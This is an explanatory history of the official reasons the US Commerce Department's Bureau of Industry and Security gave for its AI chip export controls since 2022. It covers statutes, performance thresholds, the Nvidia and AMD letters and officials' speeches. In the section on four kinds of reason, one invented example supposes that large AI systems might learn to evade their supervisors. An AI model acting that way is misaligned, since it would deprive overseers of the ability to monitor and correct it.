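# Official reasons for US semiconductor export controls since 2022

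## How US chip export rules are written and justified

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make those chips. The restrictions first applied to China and have since expanded to many other countries. A January 2025 rule also covered the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, but the government dropped that rule without enforcing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the restrictions and has published reasons with each rule: China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance, American leadership in technology and, in some documents, the dangers of powerful AI models.

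Concern about what highly capable AI might do, whoever builds it, comes from the field of AI safety. The other reasons for the controls come from a much older tradition of keeping useful goods from military rivals. It is hard to establish how far the safety concern shaped US chip policy. The published reasons are the most accessible evidence, but law and procedure determine much of what BIS writes in them.

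### The agency and its statute

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning commercial items that also have military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing national security with exporters' competitiveness as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive branch for decades.

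The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority and states the purposes of export controls. Under its statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811), the United States is to use controls only after fully considering the effect on its own economy. It is to use them only as far as necessary either to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US national security, or to significantly further US foreign policy. Controls are meant to keep items from being used in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons, terrorism, military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies, and deliberate attempts to disrupt critical infrastructure. They are also meant to preserve US military superiority, strengthen the defense industry and carry out foreign policy, expressly including the protection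 of human rights.

Under a separate paragraph, national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. The paragraph can support a restriction or count against one, because it also states that leadership depends on American firms being competitive abroad and that officials must apply controls in ways that avoid harming that leadership. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used it for both purposes. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 revision of the chip controls, cites the paragraph just after explaining that BIS had tried not to undercut American leadership. The January 2025 rule on chips and model weights quotes the same words in justifying wider controls.

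The statement of policy does not mention AI or unintended harm from a technology. Its closing provision allows BIS to use its authority only to further the listed objectives. An official who wanted to restrict chips because AI systems might slip out of human control would therefore have to justify the restriction under one of those objectives, presumably national security or foreign policy in the broadest sense.

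The Act also contains a preference for controls that allies share and a warning that unilateral ones work less well where foreign suppliers sell the same thing. The chip rules do not fit this preference well. A law-firm analysis from October 2022, Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, found the stated grounds fairly traditional (weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and human rights abuses). But it found the scope unusual, because the United States acted alone, against one country, and restricted essentially commercial items several stages further up the supply chain than the usual targets.

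### How a control works

A company that wants to sell an AI chip abroad first has to find the chip on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. According to staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, the main entries are 3A090, which covers certain high-performance chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain them.

Each entry then carries one or more "reasons for control", a technical and potentially misleading term for a short list of formal categories such as national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism. These categories determine which destinations need a license. In the 2022 rule, for example, BIS mistakenly attached a national security control to some computer technology. A commenter pointed out that this created license requirements for every country except Canada. BIS agreed in 2023 that it had not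 intended this and removed the control.

BIS has controlled the chips themselves under the category of regional stability from the start, with anti-terrorism as the fallback, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). In 2022 the regional stability requirement applied to China. By early 2025 BIS was citing the same section of the EAR for a worldwide license requirement on the most powerful chips (Federal Register, 2025). In November 2026 it amended that section again to add Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to A&O Shearman's law firm review, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS kept the same category while changing the policy under it several times, so the category is almost no help in explaining why BIS acted, and the relevant reasons are the ones officials give in prose.

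The next factor is the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If a sale needs a license, a review policy sets out how BIS is likely to decide. Under the 2023 revision, applications for D:5 countries and Macau are subject to a presumption of denial, which means that BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good cause. Applications for most other destinations have a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country.

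Some controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes one in the November 2026 rule. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that listed chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from willful avoidance of the facts.

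Two other tools extend the reach of the rules. A foreign direct product rule applies the EAR to goods made outside the United States with certain American technology, software or equipment. The Entity List names foreign parties that exporters need a license to send specified items to. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves every change to the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also restrict a single company's sales by informing it directly. Its announcement of the first chip rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), mentions restrictions of this kind on AI chips in the preceding months. These restrictions can take effect without a published rule explaining them, so any history based only on published reasons will be incomplete.

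### Measuring a chip

The list has to describe "advanced" chips by number. Since October 2023 the main number has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

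The data sheet for the A100, a data-center chip from the American designer Nvidia, lists about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. The chip's score is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Weighting by bit length stops a designer from changing the score by quoting the speed at a different bit length. At 8 bits the A100 runs twice as fast, at about 624 trillion operations a second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992.

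The 2022 rule had used a cruder measure, bits multiplied by trillions of operations a second, with a threshold of 4,800. It also tested how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The A100 scores about 4 percent above the threshold, so BIS very likely considered the chips already on the market when it chose that number. Commenters complained that "operation" was undefined, and BIS worked out the replacement measure with a technical advisory committee drawn largely from industry.

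Under the license application instructions in the Code of Federal Regulations, the TPP of multiple chips is added together. The data-center control of November 2026 applies above 12 million TPP, or roughly 2,400 A100s. These figures do not show the purpose of the controls. The same threshold applies whether a chip is used to model warheads or train a chatbot, and it would look the same whether officials were worried about the Chinese army, lost market share or runaway AI.

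### Why the reasons take the form they do

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and then issue a final rule. Anyone harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency explained it badly. Agencies therefore write the preamble, the explanatory text printed before the legal amendments, largely for judges who may review the rule. If an agency leaves out a reason, it may be unable to use that reason later to defend the rule in court.

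BIS faces much less of this pressure. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts its functions under the 2018 Act, apart from some penalty proceedings, from the general provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The previous statute had a similar exemption. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, it required no notice and comment and allowed no review of the rules in court. But in that statute, in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress also said it intended export rules to appear first as proposals, where practicable, with a meaningful opportunity for comment, a statement that Section 4821 does not include.

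BIS has used this freedom to issue the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and November 2026 as interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency has considered any comments. When industry objected to the first of them, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts, and that the 2018 Act allowed it to skip the proposal stage. A year later, in the two rules of October 2023, BIS responded to 43 comments on 78 topics. One commenter had asked it to publish the policy justifications for its existing chip and computer controls. BIS answered that it tries to share such background with its advisory committees, particularly in closed sessions, so some of its reasoning is not available to the public.

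Section 4821 still requires the President to notify one committee in each house of Congress before any amendment to the EAR and to explain the amendment's "intent and rationale", but it does not require anyone to publish that explanation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* allows the government to show a judge classified evidence privately in a case about the EAR, but says that this creates no right to review. The regulation evidently anticipates that some cases will reach court, perhaps on the ground that BIS exceeded its statutory authority.

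WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the November 2026 rule appears to stretch the Act by regulating a service, the renting out of computing power, and notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for a new law to give it such authority. In a rule's preamble, BIS has to connect the rule to a purpose that Congress listed, but it has little need to record every consideration that moved the people who wrote it. A reason may therefore appear in the preamble partly because it closely matches the statute, and the absence of a reason is weak evidence that nobody held it.

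### How much weight an official statement carries

Officials explain the rules in several settings besides the preamble. Ranked by who has to approve the words and what they commit the agency to, the order is roughly this:

1. The preamble comes first. Other departments, usually State, Defense and Energy, review it together with the rule, and it appears in the Federal Register under the agency's name. Only the amendments after it become law, but exporters and licensing officers rely on it to interpret them.
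2. Prepared testimony to Congress comes next. The White House budget office clears it under a long-standing government-wide procedure, and the official then has to defend it before legislators who control the agency's powers and money. It commits BIS to an account of its policy, though not to the meaning of any clause. Unscripted answers to members' questions deserve less weight.
3. A press release is also an agency document, but its job is publicity. The one of October 2022 summarizes the rule accurately enough and surrounds the summary with quotations from three officials, one of whom, Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler, connects American technological leadership with "values as well as innovation". Such a phrase has no legal effect.
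4. In a public briefing, officials explain a rule in their own words. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022), Kendler and Under Secretary Alan Estevez were to take questions for an hour, by audio only, on October 13, 2022. Listeners had to send their questions in writing two days ahead and could not comment. That leaves room for preparation, but the answers are still talk about a rule whose text is already fixed.
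5. A speech commits BIS to least. The speaker may work elsewhere in government, and may be talking before any rule exists.

The order reflects the sources' authority, not their candor. A national security adviser setting out strategy to a friendly audience may come closer to the real motive than a preamble that four departments have edited. In its October 2023 rule, BIS itself gave one speech some standing. It described remarks by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as an example of the administration "previewing policy" and called the controls consistent with them. Where a speech and a preamble differ, the preamble is better evidence of what the government was willing to state officially, though the speech may better reflect what the speaker thought.

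It can be unclear who wrote a rule's preamble. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the November 2026 rule. (US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026.) WilmerHale's lawyers take this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

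BIS can also change how it interprets rules it has already issued. For years it advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it now holds that its 2023 rule always covered exports of chips for such rentals to Chinese companies.

### Four kinds of reason

The reasons that bear on AI fall into four kinds. The example sentences are invented.

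- A rival-use reason is the claim that a hostile state would use chips or AI for weapons, intelligence, cyber operations or repression. "The Chinese navy would use these processors to train models that track American submarines."
- A leadership reason is the claim that the United States must stay ahead in AI or chips, whatever the particular use. "If sales continue at this rate, the American lead in AI computing will be gone within three years."
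- A misuse reason is the claim that powerful AI models could help any malicious actor, including one with no state behind it, to cause severe harm. "A model of this ability could guide a small group of amateurs through the production of a lethal virus."
- A loss-of-control reason is the claim that highly capable AI might act against the intentions of its developers or users. "Systems trained at this scale may learn to evade the people who are supposed to supervise them."

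Export controls are typically justified by how a rival might use the exported technology. In the chip rules, this reason usually comes with a supporting argument about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between its civilian and military technology sectors. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), includes this argument. It explains why BIS restricts sales to ordinary Chinese companies as well as to the army, since an exporter cannot tell which sales are safe if civilian technology flows freely to the military.

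Misuse and loss of control are the two reasons that count as safety thinking, because both place the danger in what the AI can do, whoever built it. Loss of control is the clearer sign of such thinking, because no older tradition of export control includes the idea that goods might act against their owner. An official who cites this risk very probably got the idea, directly or at second hand, from discussions of AI safety.

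An official's concern about misuse of AI is borderline evidence of AI safety thinking. Fear that terrorists will obtain biological or chemical weapons is much older than the present concern about AI models, and the 2018 Act names both terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A nonproliferation specialist who had never read about AI safety could raise the same concern by adding AI to a list of worrying technologies. It is stronger evidence when the official ties the danger to how capable the model is, and when the concern would still apply without any mention of China.

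The October 2023 preamble shows why that test needs the surrounding text. BIS wrote there that advanced AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, among other things, which could be read as a misuse reason on its own. In the next sentence, however, BIS says that China seeks such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, which makes the passage rival-use. Later in the preamble, a member of the public warns that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the whole world, and the agency's entire reply is "BIS agrees." This warning is closer to misuse, but it is weak evidence of BIS's own reasons because the words are the commenter's, the same comment praises the rule for dealing with military use, and BIS placed the exchange under a heading about agreement with the concerns behind the 2022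 rule.

Export law also suits some of the four reasons better than others. The EAR govern what leaves the country or passes to foreigners, but they cannot stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home. That limit matters little to someone worried about a rival's army, but it is a serious defect to someone worried about losing control of AI, who would have reason to look for other instruments first. One would therefore expect few loss-of-control reasons in BIS preambles, even if the officials involved took the risk seriously.

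## The October 2022 rule and its stated reasons

### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

BIS restricted the leading AI chips six weeks before it published a rule about them. The US government informed Nvidia of a new license requirement on August 26, 2022, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. AMD, a smaller American designer of the same kind of chip, faced a similar restriction, and McGregor (2022) had reported both restrictions by September 1 in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*.

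Nvidia, which stood to lose up to $400 million in sales, disclosed a new US license requirement to investors in a securities filing. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes the main passage of the filing. The requirement covered exports to China, Hong Kong and Russia of the A100 and forthcoming H100 chips, systems containing them, and technology for supporting or developing them. Any future Nvidia chip would also need a license if it roughly equaled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia reported that the government's reason was the risk that buyers would put the chips to a "military end use" or divert them to a "military end user".

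Both terms come from the EAR. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter September 2022* (2022), a law firm's bulletin, points to Section 744.21, which lets BIS write to a company and impose a license requirement if it sees an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion in China, Russia or four other countries. BIS rarely sends such letters, according to the firm. The reason BIS gave Nvidia is therefore almost word for word the test it had to meet before it could send the letter. Officials may well have believed this rival-use reason, but an official who mainly wanted to slow Chinese AI would have had to give the same one.

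In its press release of October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the letters differently, listing them among its recent actions as restrictions on chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". That item did not mention military end use. BIS used the phrase only to describe what the chips are good for and did not call the capability itself dangerous. The phrase is therefore very weak evidence of safety thinking, even though AI safety researchers often use "highly capable" for the systems they worry about.

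### The August rule on chip design software

Eleven days before the letter to Nvidia, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published a more traditional rule. *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) placed controls on two semiconductor materials, a combustion technology for gas turbines, and software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. The software turns a description of a chip's logic into the layout a factory needs. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current on and off completely surrounds the channel the current flows through. This reduces leakage, and BIS called the design key to making chips at 3 nanometers and below.

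BIS gave military reasons. It wrote that defense and aerospace companies use such software to design complex circuits, and that faster, more efficient, radiation-hardened chips would advance commercial and military applications, including satellites. The press release issued with the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) also cites defense and communications satellites. The preamble does not mention AI, although designers of later AI chips would want the best transistors available.

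The August rule is a useful comparison because BIS followed the 2018 Act's preferred approach. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed to control all four technologies in December 2021. BIS listed the technologies under national security, with anti-terrorism as a second category. On the advice of its technical advisory committees, it gave industry 30 days to comment on the software control and delayed that control for 60 days.

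In October BIS acted alone and much faster. The equipment controls took effect on October 7, the day BIS released the rule, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. BIS said in the preamble that it would not use the special procedure for emerging and foundational technologies, which includes notice and comment, because of the urgent need "to counter China's actions".

### The uses that BIS named

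Near the start of the October preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the government had considered at length how advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment enable both military modernization, "including" the development of weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. The Bureau thus presented weapons of mass destruction as part of China's military modernization and human rights abuses as a separate concern.

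According to BIS, China is using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, planning and logistics, and of its autonomous military systems. These include systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which equipment learns to recognize and counter unfamiliar signals. BIS says China is also using advanced computing to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other advanced missiles, and to analyze their effects on the battlefield. It also says China is using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for basic human rights.

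BIS says that China has already shown both the intent and the ability to use these items in such ways, and it does not base the rule on what future computers might be able to do. Its evidence is strongest for nuclear weapons. The preamble repeats BIS's 2015 finding that China's National University of Defense Technology used American processors and boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which BIS believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. It also quotes the 2021 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The assessment is good evidence that China wanted more warheads, but it does not show that a shortage of chips was holding China back.

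BIS offers much less evidence for its claims about AI. It cites no study, intelligence finding or case of the Chinese army using an AI system, and it gives no source for the surveillance claim. Classified evidence may exist, and BIS had no duty to publish it.

Exporters already needed a license to send anything subject to the EAR to 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List. The October rule extended this requirement to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. BIS explained that it did this because manufacturers outside the United States produce many of the parts for supercomputers. To justify the change, BIS described 16 of the 28 organizations in the rule's preamble: four that it listed in 2015 over supercomputers and nuclear work, five from 2019 with ties to very fast computing and the military, and seven from 2021 that supported China's military actors,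 its military modernization or its weapons programs.

The remaining 12 include six companies best known for cameras, face recognition, speech recognition or similar AI products: SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek, Dahua and Intellifusion. BIS had put them on the list in 2019 and 2020 over surveillance and repression in Xinjiang. They would have been the natural examples for the claim about AI surveillance, but the preamble passes over them and names them only in the list of entities. (BIS was not very careful with this part of the text. It wrote that all 28 had joined the Entity List between 2015 and 2021, but its own table traces one entry back to 2001 and gives August 2022 for another.)

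BIS acknowledged that chipmaking equipment has helped transform the world and serves communications, health care and transportation, but argued that the same equipment can produce chips for weapons and repression. It added that China's ability to make such advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests. This last claim is broader because it does not depend on how the chips are used, and it is the closest the preamble comes to an argument for keeping China technologically behind.

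### Where AI comes in

AI appears in four sentences of the preamble, all of them in the part about chips and supercomputers:

- Advanced computing can improve data processing and analysis, including through AI applications.
- China has announced its intent "to become the world leader in AI by 2030".
- China uses AI tools for surveillance.
- BIS intends to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or to develop AI and supercomputers further "for uses that are contrary to" American interests.

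In the first and third of these, AI is a means to better analysis or closer surveillance. The sentence about military decisions and autonomous systems does not use the term, though readers would naturally infer it. Lawyers who summarized the rule for exporters also understood AI as a means. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) mentions AI as a way of analyzing data, alongside China's supercomputers and their military uses.

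The fourth sentence is narrower than the rule. BIS wrote that it wanted to limit harmful uses of AI, but a Chinese hospital that wanted to train a model on X-ray images faced the same presumption of denial as a missile laboratory. BIS relied on its argument about military-civil fusion to justify this broader scope.

The preamble comes closest to citing technological leadership as a reason when it mentions China's 2030 goal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports the goal but does not conclude from it that the United States must stay ahead. Nor does it cite the statute's paragraph on technological leadership, as it would a year later. This is a little surprising, because three weeks before the rule Jake Sullivan had called in a speech for as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. In the press release, BIS quotes Under Secretary Estevez on the more limited aim of keeping sensitive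 technologies with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services.

BIS does not give misuse as a reason for the rule anywhere in the preamble. China is the only state whose use of AI or supercomputers it discusses, and it never considers what a terrorist group or a lone criminal might do with either. The word "anti-terrorism" appears several times, but only as the formal category that adds a license requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea. Someone searching for the word could easily mistake it for concern about terrorists using AI.

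The rule also does not cite loss of control as a reason. The closest it comes is a reference to autonomous military systems, but there BIS is concerned that better computing will make them faster and more accurate. The legal amendments after the preamble set out requirements, definitions and technical limits without arguing for them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, almost eight weeks after the rule, and senior officials in most governments began to talk publicly about the dangers of advanced AI only in 2023. An official who wanted to mention such dangers in October 2022 would have had to put a fairly unfamiliar idea into a document that needed approval from several departments. Their omission from the rule is therefore weaker evidence that officials were not worried about them than the same omission from a later rule would be.

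### What the weapons reason made possible

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technology. The 2018 Act also requires the government to control what "US persons" do in certain fields, even when they handle nothing that falls under the EAR. The term includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists these fields in the preamble, and chipmaking is not among them: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services.

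BIS connected chip factories to this list in four steps:

1. Under the existing regulations, US persons generally needed a license only if they knew that their work contributed to a prohibited use.
2. Military-civil fusion makes it harder to know which items serve such uses, so the existing controls catch less than Congress intended.
3. Advanced chips can handle the data and calculations needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. Helping China make the chips could therefore amount to supporting those weapons.
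4. The regulations let BIS inform people that an activity requires a license because it could involve support of this kind. BIS used the October rule to inform every US person at once.

From October 12, 2022, an American engineer needed a license to service, for example, a Japanese machine at a Chinese factory that made advanced logic chips, even if the Export Administration Regulations did not apply to the machine and the chips' end use was unknown. The rule treated as advanced any logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below or with non-planar transistors, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or below, and flash storage (NAND) with 128 layers or more. For some kinds of equipment, the engineer needed a license even without knowing whether the factory made such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security would apply a presumption of denial to license applications unless the factory belonged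 to a company from the United States or certain partner countries.

BIS supported the third step with its own August rule. It repeated that gate-all-around transistors allow 50 percent faster operation and would help with satellites, then added that faster chips are critical for modeling nuclear explosions and missiles. The satellite use was enough to justify an ordinary item control in August, but in October BIS needed a connection to one of the fields in the Act. This is the clearest place in the rule where legal need seems to have shaped a stated reason.

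The strength of the connection is open to doubt, since American and Soviet laboratories designed thermonuclear warheads on computers far weaker than a modern phone, and 128-layer flash memory stores the photographs on such a phone. BIS could have answered that China has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, so its designers depend on simulation far more than their predecessors did. The preamble does not include this argument, or any estimate of how much the chips in question would improve a warhead or a missile. The test BIS applied required only that an activity "could involve" support for such weapons.

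This does not show that the weapons reason was a pretext. BIS also named nuclear and missile design in the passage on chip exports, where it did not have to cite any of the listed fields because the Act lets it control items for national security or foreign policy reasons in general. But the law does explain why nuclear weapons take up so much of the argument about manufacturing. Civilian surveillance, a lost technological lead and the dangers of AI would not have given BIS authority over the engineer, however important officials thought they were.

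The press release also covers a second rule from the same day, which also addressed unknown end uses. BIS sends officials abroad to check that buyers are using American goods as promised, which requires the host government's cooperation. Under the new policy, if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List of foreign parties it has been unable to check. After another 60 days without cooperation, it could move the company to the Entity List. BIS added 31 parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine. This gives some support to the claim that the agency distrusted its information about Chinese buyers. If BIS can neither identify a military chip by looking at it nor visit the place where it ends up, it has a practical reason to restrict every sale, whether or not it also wants to hold back the whole Chinese industry.

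### Why regional stability

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the new chipmaking equipment under regional stability, as it did the chips. Apart from a passing quotation about China's "destabilizing" military modernization, BIS does not explain in the preamble how a graphics chip would destabilize a region. It does say that it used this category to address its concerns immediately.

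It also called the controls unilateral and promised to replace them with multilateral ones if an international regime adopted controls on the same items. The gate-all-around software had been listed under national security after other governments agreed to control it. The new controls were plausibly listed under regional stability because that category was available for controls no other country had accepted yet.

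### The supercomputer limit

The rule contains two main measures of computing power, which suit different uses. One defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. BIS derived the volume from a floor area of 6,400 square feet and racks 6.5 feet high, which would leave room for 400 racks side by side.

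The 64-bit figure suits weapons simulation. A program that models an explosion divides the material into small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and movement in each over a very large number of short time steps. Each calculation introduces a rounding error, and these can build up. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits and a 32-bit number about seven, so physicists generally want 64 bits for this work. Training a neural network tolerates far more error, and most developers use 16 bits or fewer for most of it.

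The limit is also close to the performance of supercomputers that already existed. Tianhe-2A, an upgrade of Tianhe-2, has a theoretical peak of about 101 petaflops, and Sunway TaihuLight has one of about 125. They are in Guangzhou and Wuxi, at two of the national supercomputing centers among the 28 organizations. The limit therefore fits the weapons reason well.

The rule's definition of a "supercomputer" can also cover a cluster that never runs a physics simulation, such as one an internet company builds to train language models. Nvidia's data sheet lists the A100's peak as 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 5,100 A100s reach 100 petaflops on paper. At 32 chips to a rack, they fill 160 racks, which is well within the rule's volume limit.

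BIS also estimated that the supercomputer control would add only five license applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the new chip and computer controls. The estimates show that BIS expected nearly all the applications to come from the ordinary trade in chips, for which the preamble offers weaker evidence. They don't measure the importance of each control, because a presumption of denial discourages applications and a small number of machines can matter a great deal to a weapons program.

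### The chip limit

In entry 3A090, BIS in effect turned the A100 test from the August letter into a general rule for individual chips. A chip needed a license only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that preceded TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory. The A100 just meets the first condition, with a score of 4,992, and reaches exactly 600 on the second.

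Together, the two conditions describe chips suited to training large AI models. The A100 meets the first because of its speed at 16 bits and below, the precisions used for most neural network computation. At 64 bits it scores only 19.5 × 64 = 1,248. The second condition matters because a large model is too big for one chip, so developers spread the training over many. After every step, the chips have to combine their results before any of them can continue.

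Some of the other uses in the preamble fit these conditions poorly. A camera network that recognizes faces or a jammer that classifies radar signals can run on single chips with slow or no connections to other chips. Such systems need a large cluster only to train their models. If BIS had mainly wanted to stop the everyday use of surveillance software, it would have had little reason to include a condition about interconnect speed.

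The case for reading 3A090 as an AI control is still not conclusive. Large physical simulations also need fast connections, because each chip must send its neighbors data about the edges of its part of the problem. AMD's MI250, which that company's restriction covered, performs about 362 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 90.5 trillion at 64 bits, and multiplying either figure by its bit length gives a score of roughly 5,790. A close relative of the MI250 powers Frontier, the American supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world on the standard public ranking. A limit that covers such a chip would have made sense to an official concerned only with warheads.

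The limits for factories fit neither purpose closely. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the A100 with a 7-nanometer process, at least one full generation beyond the 16 or 14 nanometers at which BIS drew the line for logic. Flash memory stores data and does not train models. All three limits are close to the best that Chinese manufacturers were producing then, which suggests that BIS wanted to hold them near that level. Its reasons could have been military, since BIS objects in the preamble to Chinese production of advanced chips because of what the army could do with them, but they could also have included leadership, which BIS did not give as a reason.

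### The A800

By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which has the same computing speed as the A100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The A800 still scored 4,992 on the first measure, but it did not meet the second condition, so 3A090 did not cover it and Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese buyers without a license.

A rough calculation shows what the buyers lost. Suppose that eight chips train a model together, each with its own full copy. After each step every chip holds a set of corrections to the model, and the chips must add these together. With a common method that passes the data around a ring, each chip sends

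2 × (N − 1) / N × G

where N is the number of chips and G the size of the corrections. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, G is 20 gigabytes, and each of the eight chips sends 2 × 7/8 × 20 = 35 gigabytes. The official speeds count both directions, so an A100 sends at up to 300 gigabytes a second and an A800 at up to 200. The exchange takes 0.117 seconds on the first chip and 0.175 on the second.

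The whole step takes about 5 percent longer on the A800 if the calculation itself takes a second, and about 18 percent longer if it takes a fifth of a second. Real programs lose less time because they send some of the data while the chips are still calculating. Other ways of dividing a model require more communication and slow down more. For many purposes, though, the A800 was nearly as good as the chip that BIS had banned.

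The supercomputer control closed part of this gap because it also covered chips in lower entries on the control list. An exporter still needed a license for A800s if it knew they were going into a Chinese machine above 100 petaflops. The control did not apply to smaller clusters or to sales where the exporter had no such knowledge.

The interconnect condition may have been a deliberate compromise that let Chinese companies buy fast chips for ordinary data centers but made it harder to connect them in very large numbers. Or BIS may have simply copied the specifications of the A100 and failed to foresee how easily Nvidia could change one of them. BIS dropped the condition in October 2023, so by then, at least, it did not want the A800 to escape the controls. Either way, the condition is reasonable evidence that officials were thinking about large-scale computing, and probably about training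 large models.

Where the rule applied is more informative about officials' reasons than its thresholds, which do not show why they cared about large-scale training. BIS required a license to send the restricted chips to China and, through the anti-terrorism category, to three embargoed countries, but a company in London or Dubai could buy any number without one. BIS was also willing to consider licensing equipment for factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies. Until April 2023, it let foreign companies continue to assemble and test the restricted chips in China if the finished products went to customers elsewhere.

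These exceptions make sense if the danger depends on who gets the chips. They would be strange in a rule meant mainly to limit dangerous AI regardless of who built it, since most of the companies then training the largest models were American and the rule did not restrict their supply of chips. Someone worried about safety might still have supported the rule, for instance hoping that slower Chinese competitors would give American developers more time to be careful, but BIS made no such argument in October 2022.

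## What officials said in speeches and briefings, 2022 to 2024

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before BIS released the October 2022 rule, the White House gave a broader reason for tighter export controls than any in the rule's preamble. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave it on September 16 at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that works on technology competition with China (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Now, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

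Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. Under a sliding scale with a gap of two generations, officials raise the legal limit whenever a new generation arrives, so China can always buy chips a quarter as fast as the best. If officials instead fix the limit at the speed of today's best chip, there is no gap at first, but the best chips are four times as fast as the limit after two generations and sixteen times as fast after four. An official who wants the largest possible lead has no reason to raise the limit and may well want to lower it.

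This is almost entirely the leadership reason, though Sullivan also briefly mentioned hostile uses. He said that advances in computing were driving military modernization, and that the United States had to stop competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people". He also argued that the controls on Russia had shown that export restrictions could harm an adversary and gradually weaken it on the battlefield.

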